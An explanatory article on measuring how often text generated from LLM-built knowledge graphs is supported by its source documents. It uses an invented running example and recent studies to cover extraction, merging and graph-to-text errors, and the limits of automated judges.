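# Measuring how often text generated from knowledge graphs is supported by its sources

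## Knowledge graphs, generated claims and what counts as support

A knowledge graph stores facts as a network in which entities (people, companies, places, concepts) are nodes and the relations between them are labelled links. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can now build such a graph from a pile of documents with little human help, then use it to write answers, summaries, reports and test claims. Some of what they write does not follow from the documents, because information may have been lost when the graph was built or the model may have added something when writing the text. Anyone who wants to measure how often this happens must first decide what text a sentence has to follow from and what "follow" means.

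### From documents to triples

The smallest unit of a knowledge graph is the triple, a single fact in the order subject, relation, object. Sansford, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *GraphEval*, define a graph as simply a collection of triples (e₁, r, e₂), where e₁ and e₂ come from a set of entities and r from a set of relations. In their work both are just pieces of text. An invented passage will serve as the running example:

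> Mara Dell founded Orvane in Lyon in 2009. In 2015 she left its board to join Tessio, which moved its head office from Bergen to Oslo in 2018.

Suppose that software turns it into six triples:

- (Mara Dell, founded, Orvane)
- (Orvane, place of founding, Lyon)
- (Mara Dell, left the board of, Orvane)
- (Mara Dell, joined, Tessio)
- (Tessio, head office in, Oslo)
- (Tessio, linked to, Bergen)

All the people, companies and places remain, but the dates and the order of events are lost. Tessio's move now appears only as a head office in one city and a vague link to another.

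Dates are easy to lose because a triple has no slot for them. The web standards body W3C maintains a common graph format, the Resource Description Framework (RDF). Under W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), a relation holds between two things, and relations among more than two have to be expressed indirectly. A graph is a static snapshot with no built-in way to represent time. The founding of Orvane involves a founder, a company, a city and a year, so recording all four together takes extra triples or a statement attached to a triple. RDF 1.2 supports such attachments, but whoever builds the graph has to add them.

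Sansford and colleagues describe three steps in building a graph from text. The software detects the entities, works out which expressions refer to the same entity ("she" is Dell, "its" is Orvane), and then identifies the relations between them. Developers used to write a separate component for each step, but a language model can now do all three from one prompt.

*From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) describes GraphRAG, a Microsoft system for large document collections. GraphRAG cuts documents into chunks and prompts a model to list each chunk's important entities and relations, with a short description of each. It then merges the lists, so that entities whose names match exactly become one node, repeated relations become one link with a higher weight, and a summary replaces the accumulated descriptions.

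Even in Edge and colleagues' small illustration, the extracted description goes a little beyond the source text. The source is a news item about NeoChip, a chipmaker whose shares have just begun trading and which Quantum Systems acquired in 2016. The extracted description has Quantum Systems owning NeoChip from 2016 until NeoChip went public. That is a sensible guess, but nothing in the item shows how long Quantum Systems kept the company. Edge and colleagues treat extraction as a form of summarising, and they acknowledge that the relations it yields may not be explicit in the text.

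### What software writes from a graph

The simplest generated texts describe a few triples. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues, 2026) tests models on this task with WebNLG, a standard collection in which each graph has one to seven triples and each text has a few sentences. From the example graph, a model might write "Mara Dell founded Orvane in Lyon and later joined Tessio". The word "later" adds information that isn't in the triples, though it happens to agree with the passage.

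Producing answers and reports about a whole document collection takes more steps. GraphRAG divides its graph into communities of closely connected nodes and writes a report on each. When the material for a larger community is too long to fit, it builds that report partly from the reports on smaller communities. When a user asks a question, the model drafts partial answers from batches of reports, scores each draft for helpfulness from 0 to 100, discards those that score zero and combines the rest. A sentence in the final answer can therefore be several rewrites removed from the source documents.

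Researchers also use graphs to write claims for datasets, mostly to train or test fact-checking models. *FactCG* (2025) builds a graph from a document, selects a part that spans several links, and has a model write a claim from it, so that checking the claim requires combining several facts. *SynClaimEval* (Elaraby and Maheswari, 2025) first has a language model condense the document to at most 1,000 words and extract triples from the summary. The pipeline then joins up to three triples into a path and writes a claim from it. The model creates unverifiable claims by inserting an unsupported relation, and contradictory ones by corrupting a link, for instance by reversing it.

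Each claim's label comes from the procedure used to generate it, so an error in that procedure puts a wrong label in the dataset. Three annotators checked 540 of Elaraby and Maheswari's claims against the source text and agreed with 97% to 99% of the labels. However, the sample included only claims written directly from summaries, without a knowledge graph.

### Entailment, neutral and contradiction

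The terms for judging such sentences come from natural language inference (NLI), the task of labelling how one text, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise, which is taken as given. Keinan and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks*, give their annotators rules for the three labels. Entailment means that the hypothesis must be true given the premise, and contradiction means that it must be false. Neutral means that the premise leaves it open. With the passage as the premise, "Dell founded a company in Lyon" is entailed, "Dell founded Orvane in 2012" is contradicted, and "Orvane makes medical devices" is neutral. Annotators judge from the premise alone, accepting a paraphrase however different its wording and marking a plausible but unstated detail as neutral.

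Entailment runs in one direction. "Dell founded Orvane" entails "Dell founded a company", but the reverse doesn't hold, so a premise normally doesn't entail a hypothesis more specific than itself.

Entailment in NLI is looser than entailment in formal logic. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) illustrates the difference with an example: "Tom is tall and thin" formally entails "Tom is tall" whatever "tall" and "thin" mean. Most NLI judgments depend on what the words mean. For instance, "Dell left Orvane's board" entails "Dell had been on Orvane's board" only because of the meaning of "left". The same paper also defines entailment more simply, saying that a text T entails a hypothesis h if h is true in every possible world where all the sentences of T are true. W3C defines entailment between two graphs in nearly the same words.

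In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) offer a practical test for annotators. Evidence P supports a sentence s if an ordinary hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s." P can be paragraphs or part of a knowledge graph. The sentence has to be understandable on its own, since annotators can't judge "He was 25 years old" without knowing who he is and what time the sentence refers to.

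Their hard cases show how much readers rely on what they already know. Suppose the evidence gives the running times of three films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The reader has to add the times and know that those three films make up the trilogy. So "without outside knowledge" is never quite literal, and whoever runs a check has to write down which outside knowledge is allowed.

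A claim counts as supported, or entailed, if a careful reader of the premise would accept the whole claim without outside knowledge. If the premise contradicts even one part of the claim, or does not establish that part, the claim is unsupported.

Careful readers can disagree about labels. Keinan and Tsarfaty's two annotators, working on Hebrew text, gave the same label to 84.5% of 303 pairs. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, had five people label each of 225 pairs from an older dataset built on photo captions, and all five agreed on only 105. Even where the vote split three to two, average confidence was 4.67 on a scale of 1 to 6. The same people then judged the same hypotheses with the photo in place of the caption, and the majority label changed for 51.1% of them. Riedler and colleagues had picked items likely to change, so that figure doesn't show how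 often a new premise changes the label in general. But the result does show that a label depends on both the premise and the hypothesis.

Studies disagree about which label causes the trouble. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) attributes it to neutral, which covers both sentences unrelated to the premise and sentences that add detail to it. In Keinan and Tsarfaty's data, however, neutral was the easy label. Their annotators matched the assigned label on about 95% of neutral pairs, against 63% and 81% of contradictions. Neutral was probably easy because its hypotheses came from other documents. An extra detail about the right person at the right company is harder to catch, and such unsupported detail matters most for text generated from graphs.

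### Supported and true are different things

Suppose Mara Dell really is an engineer with decades of experience. The sentence "Dell, an experienced engineer, joined Tessio" is then true but still unsupported, because neither the passage nor the graph mentions her profession. The judging instructions in *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) explicitly classify a triple as hallucinated if it can be confirmed only with knowledge from outside the source.

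A claim can also be supported but false. If the passage has the year wrong and Dell founded Orvane in 2008, then "Dell founded Orvane in 2009" is supported but false. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately do not judge factuality, and they leave the quality of the source to a separate measure. *OntoKG-EQ* (Nasir, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) points out that provenance, the record of which source a fact came from, does not establish that the source is right.

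Checking whether a claim is true is different from checking whether its source supports it. *Towards LLM-KG Symbiosis for Reducing Factual Hallucinations* (Dolci, Jovanovik and Hose, 2026) proposes checking truth by comparing a model's claims with large public graphs. Those graphs are incomplete, so a missing fact is poor evidence that a claim is false, and the proposed design includes an "uncertain" verdict for such cases.

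Papers use the word "hallucination" in different senses, so a reported hallucination rate means little without the paper's definition. Dolci and colleagues separate intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the input a model received, from extrinsic ones, which only an outside source could verify. *HalluGuard* (2025) uses a single label, "hallucinated", for both. Sansford and colleagues use the term only relative to the context the model was given.

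### The graph and the source are different yardsticks

Here are four claims a model might write about Dell, with the verdict each would get when checked against the six triples and against the passage.

| Claim | Premise: the graph | Premise: the passage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dell founded Orvane in Lyon | supported | supported |
| Dell joined Tessio in Oslo | supported | unsupported |
| Dell left Orvane before Tessio moved to Oslo | unsupported | supported |
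| Dell, an experienced engineer, joined Tessio | unsupported | unsupported |

The graph lists one head office for Tessio, in Oslo, and has no dates. A reader with only the triples would accept that Dell joined Tessio in Oslo, although a very strict reader might object that companies also hire elsewhere. A reader with the passage would not accept it, because Dell joined in 2015 and the head office was in Bergen until 2018. Whether the passage contradicts the claim or is neutral is arguable, since Tessio may already have had a branch in Oslo, but the claim is unsupported either way. Checking the claim that Dell left Orvane before the move requires two dates that are in the passage but missing from the graph.

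Two of the four claims fail when checked against the graph, and two fail when checked against the source, so the failure rate is 50% in both cases. But the two checks give different results for half the claims, so matching rates don't show that the graph can replace the source.

Whether to check generated text against the graph or the source depends on the question. A check against the graph tests only whether the text matches what the model was given, while a check against the source also covers errors made in building the graph. Readers of the finished text care about the whole process, so the source check is the one that matters to them.

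Another, narrower premise is the evidence that a system provides with its answer. Nasir and colleagues check this separately because the graph can fully support a result while the accompanying explanation omits the observations that decided it. Of 21 financial findings they re-examined, 19 came with sufficient evidence and the other two lacked trading-volume figures. In the example, an answer that cited only the passage's first sentence for Dell's move to Tessio would fail this test but pass against the full passage.

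### The unsupported-claim rate

The calculation itself is short:

**unsupported-claim rate = unsupported claims ÷ all claims checked**

Many authors report the supported rate instead of the unsupported rate. *Faithful and Complete LLM-Assisted Automated Construction of Hierarchical Hardware Knowledge Graphs* (2026) defines faithfulness as the share of extracted properties that their references support, so the unsupported rate is one minus faithfulness. Each property is checked only against the chunk of text from which the software took it. The comparison system has to quote its own references, and its properties also fail if the quotation does not appear word for word in the input, so a correct property with a garbled quotation counts as unsupported.

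Any such number has to be reported with four facts, including the premise (for the reasons above) and the unit counted. Sansford and colleagues call a whole output inconsistent if even one triple in it fails, which gives much higher figures than counting claims. For example, if 5% of claims are unsupported, each text has ten claims and errors are independent, then about 40% of texts contain at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40).

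The labels matter just as much. Counting only contradictions when checking the four Dell claims against the graph would give a rate of 0%, compared with the 50% above.

Finally, a rate depends on who judged the texts. Priyanka and colleagues had two other language models judge the same GPT-5 mini texts, using the same questions about faithfulness to the graph. One found a failure in 9.2% of the texts and the other in 3.4%. For the Dell claims, a usable statement of the result would be that one human reader judged the 4 claims against the passage and found 2 unsupported, counting both neutral and contradiction as unsupported.

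## Errors made when documents are turned into a graph

The passage supports all six Dell triples, although they leave out its dates. Software can easily be less accurate, because it can record something the passage doesn't support at every stage of building a graph, from splitting the documents to cleaning up the finished nodes. Any text later written from the graph can repeat the error.

### Splitting the documents

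Models usually read long documents in chunks. *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas* (Abolhasani, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE-KG, which cuts technical documents into chunks of 100 to 200 tokens, about a paragraph each, without breaking sentences. If the cut falls after the first Dell sentence, the next chunk opens with "In 2015 she left its board to join Tessio" and names neither Dell nor Orvane. A model given only this chunk might write (she, joined, Tessio). *TripleGrader* (2026), which presents a tool for reviewing triples, mentions leftover pronouns as a known fault of automatic extraction. The model might also take "its" to mean Tessio, the only company named in the chunk, and record that Dell left Tessio's board. To reduce such errors, TRACE-KG gives the model up to four earlier chunks when it looks for entities, but lets it extract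 only from the current one.

Tables are especially prone to errors when documents are split into chunks, because a number separated from its column heading may lose its unit or the conditions under which it holds. The pipeline in *Faithful and Complete LLM-Assisted Automated Construction of Hierarchical Hardware Knowledge Graphs* therefore keeps every table in one chunk, however long the table is.

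Giving the model the whole document at once avoids these cuts but omits many more facts. The same hardware study used GPT-5.4 to build graphs from 20 datasheets, both in one pass and in chunks. The one-pass graphs fully covered only 10.5% of the supported facts in the chunked graphs, while the chunked graphs fully covered 83.6% of the supported facts in the one-pass graphs. These omissions matter whenever the graph is the premise against which text is checked.

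### Extracting entities and relations

Negations and conditions are easy to lose when a sentence is reduced to a subject, a relation and an object. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *LinearRAG* that "Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for his theory of relativity" can turn into (Einstein, won Nobel Prize for, theory of relativity). Lost dates caused a similar error in the claim that Dell joined Tessio in Oslo.

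TRACE-KG tries to keep such conditions by attaching qualifiers to each relation, with separate fields for time, place, uncertainty and so on. Abolhasani and colleagues tested the qualifiers on 25 articles from MINE-1, a benchmark that measures whether a graph retains the facts in an article. As judged by a language model, the graphs supported 91.4% of 375 statements with qualifiers and 82.4% without them. Removing any other single component caused a smaller drop.

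Extraction can also reverse a relation. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence in which CAM6 is the atmospheric component of the climate model CESM2. An extraction model may put the grammatical subject first and write (CAM6, hasComponent, CESM2). The paper's software rejects this triple because its rules allow a climate model to have a component, but not the other way round. Such a rule helps only when the two entities are of different types. It would not catch a swap of Bergen and Oslo in the account of Tessio's move, because both are cities.

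Finally, the model may add information it learned in training. From the Dell passage it could produce (Tessio, based in, Norway), although the passage never mentions Norway. Most readers would accept this triple because they know Oslo is in Norway. The model can add a founder's nationality or a company's industry in the same way, and a reviewer who knows that the added fact is true may not notice that the document doesn't state it.

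### Merging duplicates and rewriting descriptions

Suppose another document in the collection mentions a different Mara Dell, who ran a bakery in Ghent. GraphRAG's exact-name matching would merge the two women into one node. A rule in *Extracting ontology-compliant knowledge from scientific text describing irradiated materials* (2026) carries a similar risk. It merges two nodes of the same class when their details differ but don't conflict, and founding Orvane doesn't conflict with running a bakery. The graph would then support the claim that Orvane's founder once ran a bakery in Ghent, which no document supports. A check made before the merge would miss this error because each triple correctly records what its own document states.

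Near-identical names also cause errors. Acharya and colleagues point out that ACCESS-ESM1 and ACCESS-ESM1.5 are different climate models, although software that compares names by meaning may rate them as very similar. They use stricter string matching for such names. But *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction and Robust Evidence Retrieval for Indian Knowledge Systems* (2026) notes that conservative merging can split one entity across several nodes, and that merging relations can lose their links to the evidence or make those links too broad.

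Abolhasani and colleagues checked 249 of TRACE-KG's decisions about entities in three related technical standards. They found 222 correct decisions, 11 false merges (4.4%) and 16 changes that distorted an entity's attributes (6.4%). Some of the 249 decisions were to leave an entity alone, so the error rate among actual merges may be higher than 4.4%. In a separate sample of 120 entities, they found nine duplicates that the software should have merged. The hardware study found no errors in 50 merges, but even if those were a random sample, the true error rate could be as high as about 6%. *MELD* (2026) reports a false-merge rate of 1.3% for a different task, combining whole claims from the memories of several AI agents.

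After a merge, some systems have a model rewrite the combined entry's descriptions as one. Three accurate notes about Tessio (Dell joined in 2015, the head office was in Bergen until 2018, it is now in Oslo) could become the false statement "Dell joined Tessio's Oslo head office in 2015". The 16 distorted attributes in the TRACE-KG check suggest that rewriting deserves as much attention as merging. The hardware pipeline avoids some of this risk by having the model issue only instructions such as "merge" or "rename", which an ordinary program applies to the stored originals. Its developers chose this design because they had noticed that models alter information when asked to repeat it.

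### Distortion and fabrication in the TRACE-KG audit

Abolhasani and colleagues also audited 64 extracted relations by hand. They took these from the graphs of the 25 MINE-1 articles, half from fact checks that the graph had passed and half from checks it had failed. For each one, they compared the first entity, the relation and the second entity with the chunk cited as the source, making 192 judgments. The table gives their four categories, each with an invented example of a relation between Dell and Orvane.

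| Category | Dell example | Passed checks | Failed checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully grounded: the chunk states it accurately | "founded" | 88 | 77 |
| Over-generalised: correct but less specific | "was involved with" | 6 | 9 |
| Distorted: present in the chunk, but with a changed meaning or a dropped condition | "left the company" (she left its board) | 2 | 6 |
| Hallucinated: no basis in the chunk | "sold" | 0 | 4 |
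| Total | | 96 | 96 |

Eight elements were distorted and four were fabricated, and six of the eight distortions were in the relation. TRACE-KG's design probably explains much of this. The model is allowed to connect only entities that the software has already found in the chunk, so it has little room to invent a person or a company, but it still has to put the relation into words. Abolhasani and colleagues conclude that even when a check fails, the content is usually in the source but badly rendered. With so few elements, though, the eight-to-four split could easily be due to chance.

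Over-generalisation was more common than distortion or hallucination, but a vaguer statement usually still follows from the source. Counting only distorted and hallucinated elements as unsupported gives 12 of 192, or about 6%. That overstates the problem, because failed checks made up half the sample but fewer than a tenth of all checks. Weighting failed and passed checks by how often they occur lowers the figure to about 3%.

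On the other hand, a single unsupported element makes the whole triple unsupported. The ten unsupported elements from failed checks include six relations, so they affect between 6 and 10 of the 32 triples, or 19% to 31%, compared with 10% of the elements.

### Why finding the quotation is not enough

Auditing by hand is slow, so many developers want an automated check for every triple. *TRIAGE* (2026) describes a common starting point, in which the model returns the source span (the text from which it took the triple). Software can then search the document for that span.

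Acharya and colleagues checked the quoted span for each triple that Gemini-2.5-pro had extracted from climate-science papers. They converted each PDF to text with a separate program, olmOCR, and used the string-matching library RapidFuzz to score the span's similarity to that text from 0 to 100. They called a triple hallucinated if its span scored below a threshold.

| Similarity threshold | Below threshold, all spans | Below threshold, without tables and figures |
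| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 7.74% | 1.44% |
| 75 | 6.79% | 1.04% |
| 70 | 6.14% | 0.63% |

Excluding spans that interpret tables and figures removes most of the apparent hallucination. Acharya and colleagues attribute this to the two programs reading tables and figures differently, so an accurate quotation may fail to match. That is a good reason not to treat 7.74% as a rate of fabrication. But tables and figures may also be harder to extract from, and excluding them would hide those errors. Abolhasani and colleagues checked 47 facts that TRACE-KG had taken from the figures, tables and other non-text parts of an equipment standard, and found that the source supported 42.

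The lower figure, 1.44%, isn't a rate of unsupported triples either, because the similarity score compares only the quotation with the document, not the triple. If a model wrote (Mara Dell, founded, Tessio) and cited "Mara Dell founded Orvane in Lyon in 2009" from the document, the quotation would score 100 even though it doesn't support the triple.

Approximate matching can accept a misquotation. Changing 2009 to 2008 in that sentence lowers the score only to about 98 under RapidFuzz's basic formula. Changing "did not win" to "won" in the Einstein sentence gives a score of about 92 under the same formula, well above the strictest threshold in the table.

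Acharya and colleagues' results show that software can find a triple's quotation even when the quotation does not support the triple. In their full run on 2,000 papers, the matching step kept 38,386 of 39,964 triples. Gemini-2.5-flash then judged whether each triple's quotation supported it, accepting 94.38% and rejecting about 2,160 triples. Without the matching step, the judge accepted 94.05%, so matching had almost no effect on the share of triples judged to be supported.

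The judge's instructions allowed it to use its own knowledge to fill in entity names, which may have made it lenient. Still, the same model agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 97.7% of 1,000 triples.

One triple from the run lists CLM4.0, a land-surface model, as a component of the climate model FIO-ESM v2.0. The quotation attached to it is genuine and describes an upgrade of the land model to CLM4.0, but it doesn't mention FIO-ESM. The pipeline's final check rejected the triple, while annotators who had read the surrounding paper accepted it. Both verdicts can be right, because one is based on the quotation alone and the other on the whole paper.

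### Support in the source and agreement with a reference graph

Other audits against source text give very different rates, partly because they use different tests. In the hardware study, a language model rated 98.8% of properties from the chunked pipeline as supported by the source, compared with 76.1% from the one-pass version. Bad quoting may explain some of the gap, since only the one-pass version had to quote its sources word for word.

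*A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports a much larger audit, of 6,014 triples extracted by DualGraph, a system that searches the web and writes long reports. It classes 1.48% as related to the evidence but not directly stated in it, 0.65% as having no grounding and 0.27% as subtly distorted. Fabrication was more common than distortion, the opposite of the TRACE-KG result, though the categories don't match exactly. It is unclear from the account of the audit whether people or a model judged the triples. One distorted triple reversed cause and effect, presenting misrepresentation in the media as worsening legal barriers for transgender people instead of resulting from them. The system later found evidence that many of the triples not directly stated were true, but they were unsupported when it added them to the graph.

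Many researchers compare extracted triples with a reference graph that experts made from the same text, instead of checking them against the text itself. They report precision, the share of extracted triples that match the reference. *LLM-Guided Ontology-Driven Knowledge Graph Construction from Unstructured Text* (2026) counts a relation as correct only if both entities and the relation type match exactly, and adds an approximate score to allow for small differences in wording. Under exact matching, (Orvane, founded by, Mara Dell) would be an error if the reference had the equivalent (Mara Dell, founded, Orvane).

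Bykampadi, Mokaria and colleagues (2026) measured both in *From Extraction to Governed Memory*. They compared a system called MAGG, in which language-model reviewers approve, revise or reject each triple, with software that inserts triples directly. On SciERC, a collection of annotated scientific texts, strict precision was 0.129 for MAGG and 0.066 for direct insertion. If these figures were rates of support, around nine in ten triples would be unsupported.

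Human annotators who read the source evidence reached a very different result. Two of them reviewed 120 triples without knowing which system had produced each one, and a third settled disagreements.

| Where the triple came from | Triples reviewed | Fully or partly supported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAGG only | 40 | 85.0% |
| Direct insertion only | 40 | 62.5% |
| Both systems | 20 | 85.0% |
| Revised by MAGG's reviewers | 20 | 100% |

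The difference arises mainly because SciERC doesn't list every fact in its texts, so a triple that the source supports counts as an error if the annotators never recorded it. The human figures, by contrast, are on the high side because they include partly supported triples.

Extra detail creates a similar problem. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) calls an output over-detailed when its core is right but it contains more than the reference. The model might have taken the addition from the document or invented it, and the reference alone isn't enough to tell which.

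A reference can also contain things that the source never mentions. Acharya and colleagues compared 139 papers with lists of models, experiments and other entities that the papers' authors had selected from an online form. Only 50.78% of the listed entities appeared in the text. A system that added the missing entities from memory would score better against those lists, even though the papers don't mention them.

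*GraphMERT* (2025) scores a graph's source support and medical validity separately. The first score is the share of triples that their source text supports. The second comes from prompting a model to judge whether each triple is valid as a medical statement, without giving it the source. A triple that a model generated from its training data rather than from the source text could pass the second test and fail the first.

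## Errors made when a graph is turned into text

The model that turns a graph's triples into sentences can change them or add to them, so the text can be wrong even when the graph is perfect. To study this step alone, researchers usually give a model a few triples and compare its text with them. Because the text is checked only against the graph, the results don't show whether any source document supports it.

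### Types of error

*XQDT* (Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent, 2026) sorts the differences between a graph and a text into incorrect, omitted and extra facts. In its example, a graph of five triples gives Marie Curie's birthplace (Warsaw), birth year, death year, field and discovery of radium. The text gives her birthplace as Krakow and omits her death year. It also adds that she moved to Paris and that Pierre Curie was her husband. Both additions are true, which makes them easy to overlook, but neither is in the graph. The graph therefore supports three of the six facts in the text, so the unsupported-claim rate is 50%.

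The missing death year doesn't affect that rate, which counts only what the text states. A system could score 0% by writing one supported sentence and leaving out the remaining triples, so omissions need to be measured separately. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues use recall, the share of triples that the text conveys correctly, which is three out of five here.

Priyanka and colleagues divide unsupported content further, into elaborations, corrupted names or values, and wrong relations. With the Dell triples, the errors might look like this:

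| Error | The graph has | The text has |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsupported elaboration | (Mara Dell, joined, Tessio) | Dell joined Tessio as chief executive |
| Corrupted name | (Mara Dell, founded, Orvane) | Maria Dell founded Orvane |
| Reversed relation | (Mara Dell, founded, Orvane) | Orvane founded Mara Dell |
| Strengthened relation | (Tessio, linked to, Bergen) | Tessio has an office in Bergen |
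| Omission | (Tessio, linked to, Bergen) | Nothing about Bergen |

Reversals are obvious when they produce nonsense, as in Priyanka and colleagues' example of a novel that is the author of its writer. They are much harder to spot when both entities are of the same kind, such as two companies, one of which bought the other.

Strengthened relations are harder still to detect, because the stronger wording is often true. Priyanka and colleagues found "plays for" where the graph had only "club", "county seat" where it had "largest city", and "official language" where it had "language". The stronger wording can still be false, since a footballer may have left the club and a county's largest city may not be its seat. Vague relations like "linked to" probably make this error more likely, because a fluent sentence needs a more definite verb.

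### Combining several triples

Most sentences draw on more than one triple, and some pipelines that write test claims, including Elaraby and Maheswari's, deliberately join up to three. Suppose that 95% of the triples in a graph are right and that errors are independent. The chance that all three parts of a three-triple claim are right is then

**0.95³ ≈ 0.86**

so about one claim in seven has at least one wrong part. For five triples the figure is 77%, and for seven it is 70%.

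Counting only errors in the parts, 86% of three-triple claims would have no wrong part if errors were independent. This is close to the worst case of 85%, which would occur if no two errors fell in the same claim. If errors always fell together in the same claims, the figure would be 95%.

A claim can be wrong even when all its parts are right. "Orvane's founder joined Tessio in Oslo" combines three correct triples, but Tessio's head office was still in Bergen when she joined. Anyone who checked each triple separately would mark this claim as supported. If one in ten of the claims with correct parts had this kind of error, the share of supported claims would fall from 86% to about 77%.

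Falsely merging the two Mara Dells also leads to invalid joins. The merged node has both women's links, so a program that searches for paths through the graph will tend to use it more often than an ordinary node.

A model can also add a purpose or cause that no triple contains when it joins triples with words like "to" or "because". The passage supports "Dell left Orvane's board to join Tessio", but the graph records only that she left one and joined the other.

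### Error rates on WebNLG and DART

Priyanka and colleagues' October 2026 benchmark compares six systems on three datasets. Two are editions of WebNLG. The third is DART, whose graphs come partly from Wikipedia tables and partly from WebNLG, so the three sets of results aren't independent.

The researchers fine-tuned two of the systems, T5-large and T5-Gemma2, by training them further on each dataset's own pairs of graphs and texts. The other four were general-purpose models prompted with instructions and three worked examples. These ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off or, for GPT-5 mini, at its minimal setting.

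Two more language models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, then judged each text against its graph. They answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the graph supported every fact, whether names and values were correct, and whether the relations were correct. A text counts as a failure in the table if the judge answered "no" to any question. The table covers the 1,862 test graphs in the 2017 edition of WebNLG, and its last two columns use DeepSeek's verdicts.

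| System | Type | Failures, DeepSeek | Failures, GLM | Graphs of 1–2 triples | Graphs of 4–7 triples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5-Gemma2 | Fine-tuned | 23.2% | 16.4% | 9% | 38% |
| T5-large | Fine-tuned | 17.5% | 12.1% | 8% | 26% |
| Granite-4.2-30B | Prompted | 9.7% | 5.3% | 6% | 13% |
| GPT-5 mini | Prompted | 9.2% | 3.4% | 4% | 12% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | Prompted | 8.5% | 3.5% | 5% | 12% |
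| Gemma-4-31B | Prompted | 4.5% | 2.4% | 3% | 5% |

The fine-tuned systems failed on 12% to 23% of their texts, depending on the system and the judge, while the prompted systems failed on 2% to 10%. The fine-tuned systems' failures also tended to be more serious. By DeepSeek's verdicts, T5-large failed all three questions on 146 texts and T5-Gemma2 on 198, compared with 20 to 46 for each prompted system.

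For DART, Priyanka and colleagues report only the average share of questions that the texts passed, not a failure rate. This share was between 0.82 and 0.92 for the fine-tuned systems and between 0.95 and 0.99 for the prompted ones, so the prompted systems again did better.

Omissions followed a similar pattern. For graphs of four or more triples, DeepSeek flagged about 27% of the fine-tuned systems' texts as missing at least one triple, compared with 4% to 6% of the prompted systems' texts.

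The error rate can be expected to rise somewhat with graph size, because a longer text has more places to go wrong. T5-large failed on 4.6% of single-triple graphs. If every triple carried that risk independently, it would fail on about 21% of five-triple graphs, but the rate measured using DeepSeek was 31%. For GPT-5 mini, the same calculation predicts 17%, and the measured rate was 11%. T5-large therefore seems to have trouble combining triples, beyond the risk of error in each one, while GPT-5 mini made no more errors per triple on larger graphs than on small ones. This comparison counts only the errors that DeepSeek detected.

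Anyone who relied on BLEU, a common score for how closely a text's wording matches human-written references, would miss these differences. T5-large had the highest BLEU score of the six on this dataset.

### What the judges missed

To test the judges, one of the benchmark's authors read the texts that T5-large and Nemotron-3-Ultra had written from the same 110 graphs. A second author reviewed every fault the first had recorded and all the judges' objections that the first had rejected. They found unsupported content in 14 of T5-large's texts and 9 of Nemotron's, a difference that could be due to chance.

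T5-large and Nemotron made quite different errors. Ten of T5-large's texts had a corrupted name or value or a wrong relation, and three had unsupported elaborations. The only errors in Nemotron's nine faulty texts were unsupported elaborations.

DeepSeek caught all ten of the corruptions and wrong relations, and GLM caught eight. But the judges flagged only one of the twelve elaborations. The instructions don't seem to be the cause, because the question about unsupported facts included an example of this error, in which a text says a novel from the United States was published in English although the graph doesn't mention its language.

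DeepSeek and the human judges found similar failure rates for Nemotron but largely disagreed about which texts were faulty. DeepSeek's rate was 8.5% on the full test set, and the human rate was 8.2% in the sample. Within the sample, DeepSeek flagged six Nemotron texts, five of them wrongly, and missed eight of the nine faulty ones.

Priyanka and colleagues conclude that the judges' figures measure the rate of hard errors (contradictions and corrupted entities), and that the prompted systems clearly make fewer of them. The 2% to 10% range is therefore not the share of texts with any unsupported content. The judges caught some strengthened relations in the full dataset, such as "plays for", but they must have missed most elaborations if the sample is at all typical.

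The human check covers only one prompted system, and nine faulty texts in 110 are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%. The second author could also see the judges' explanations, which may have influenced the final decisions. An error that the first author and both judges missed would not have been reviewed, so the judges may have missed more than the figures suggest.

Still, Efimov-Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in a different test. They altered graphs so that they knew which facts were missing, incorrect or extra in the matching texts, and prompted GPT-5.1 to list them. They scored the lists by F1, a measure that combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100. GPT-5.1 scored 82 for missing facts, 78 for incorrect ones and only 18 for extra ones.

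An omitted or incorrect fact corresponds to a triple in the graph, so a checker can find it by comparing each triple with the text. An extra fact has no corresponding triple, so the checker has to notice it in the text. The scoring may exaggerate the difference, because the model also had to write a triple for each extra fact instead of picking one from the graph. But the task is feasible, since smaller models that Efimov-Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned for it scored up to 82 on extra facts.

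### When the model remembers a different fact

Some errors arise because what a model learned in training conflicts with the graph. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in nine open-weight models. They prepared 2,847 sets of one to nine triples about local Czech and Slovak subjects, some true, some with swapped entities and some fictional.

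One altered set gave 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain. Despite instructions to keep every value exactly as given, Llama 4 Scout wrote the real date, 1620, which made its sentence true but unsupported by the graph.

Such cases seem to have been uncommon. A judge model, Kimi K3, rated faithfulness from 1 to 5, with an average of 4.49 for true triples and 4.44 for altered ones. Another judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, gave a gap of 0.18 instead of 0.05, but its ratings agreed less well with those of human annotators. Kochelka and colleagues also explicitly told the models to treat the triples as authoritative, and the scores barely changed.

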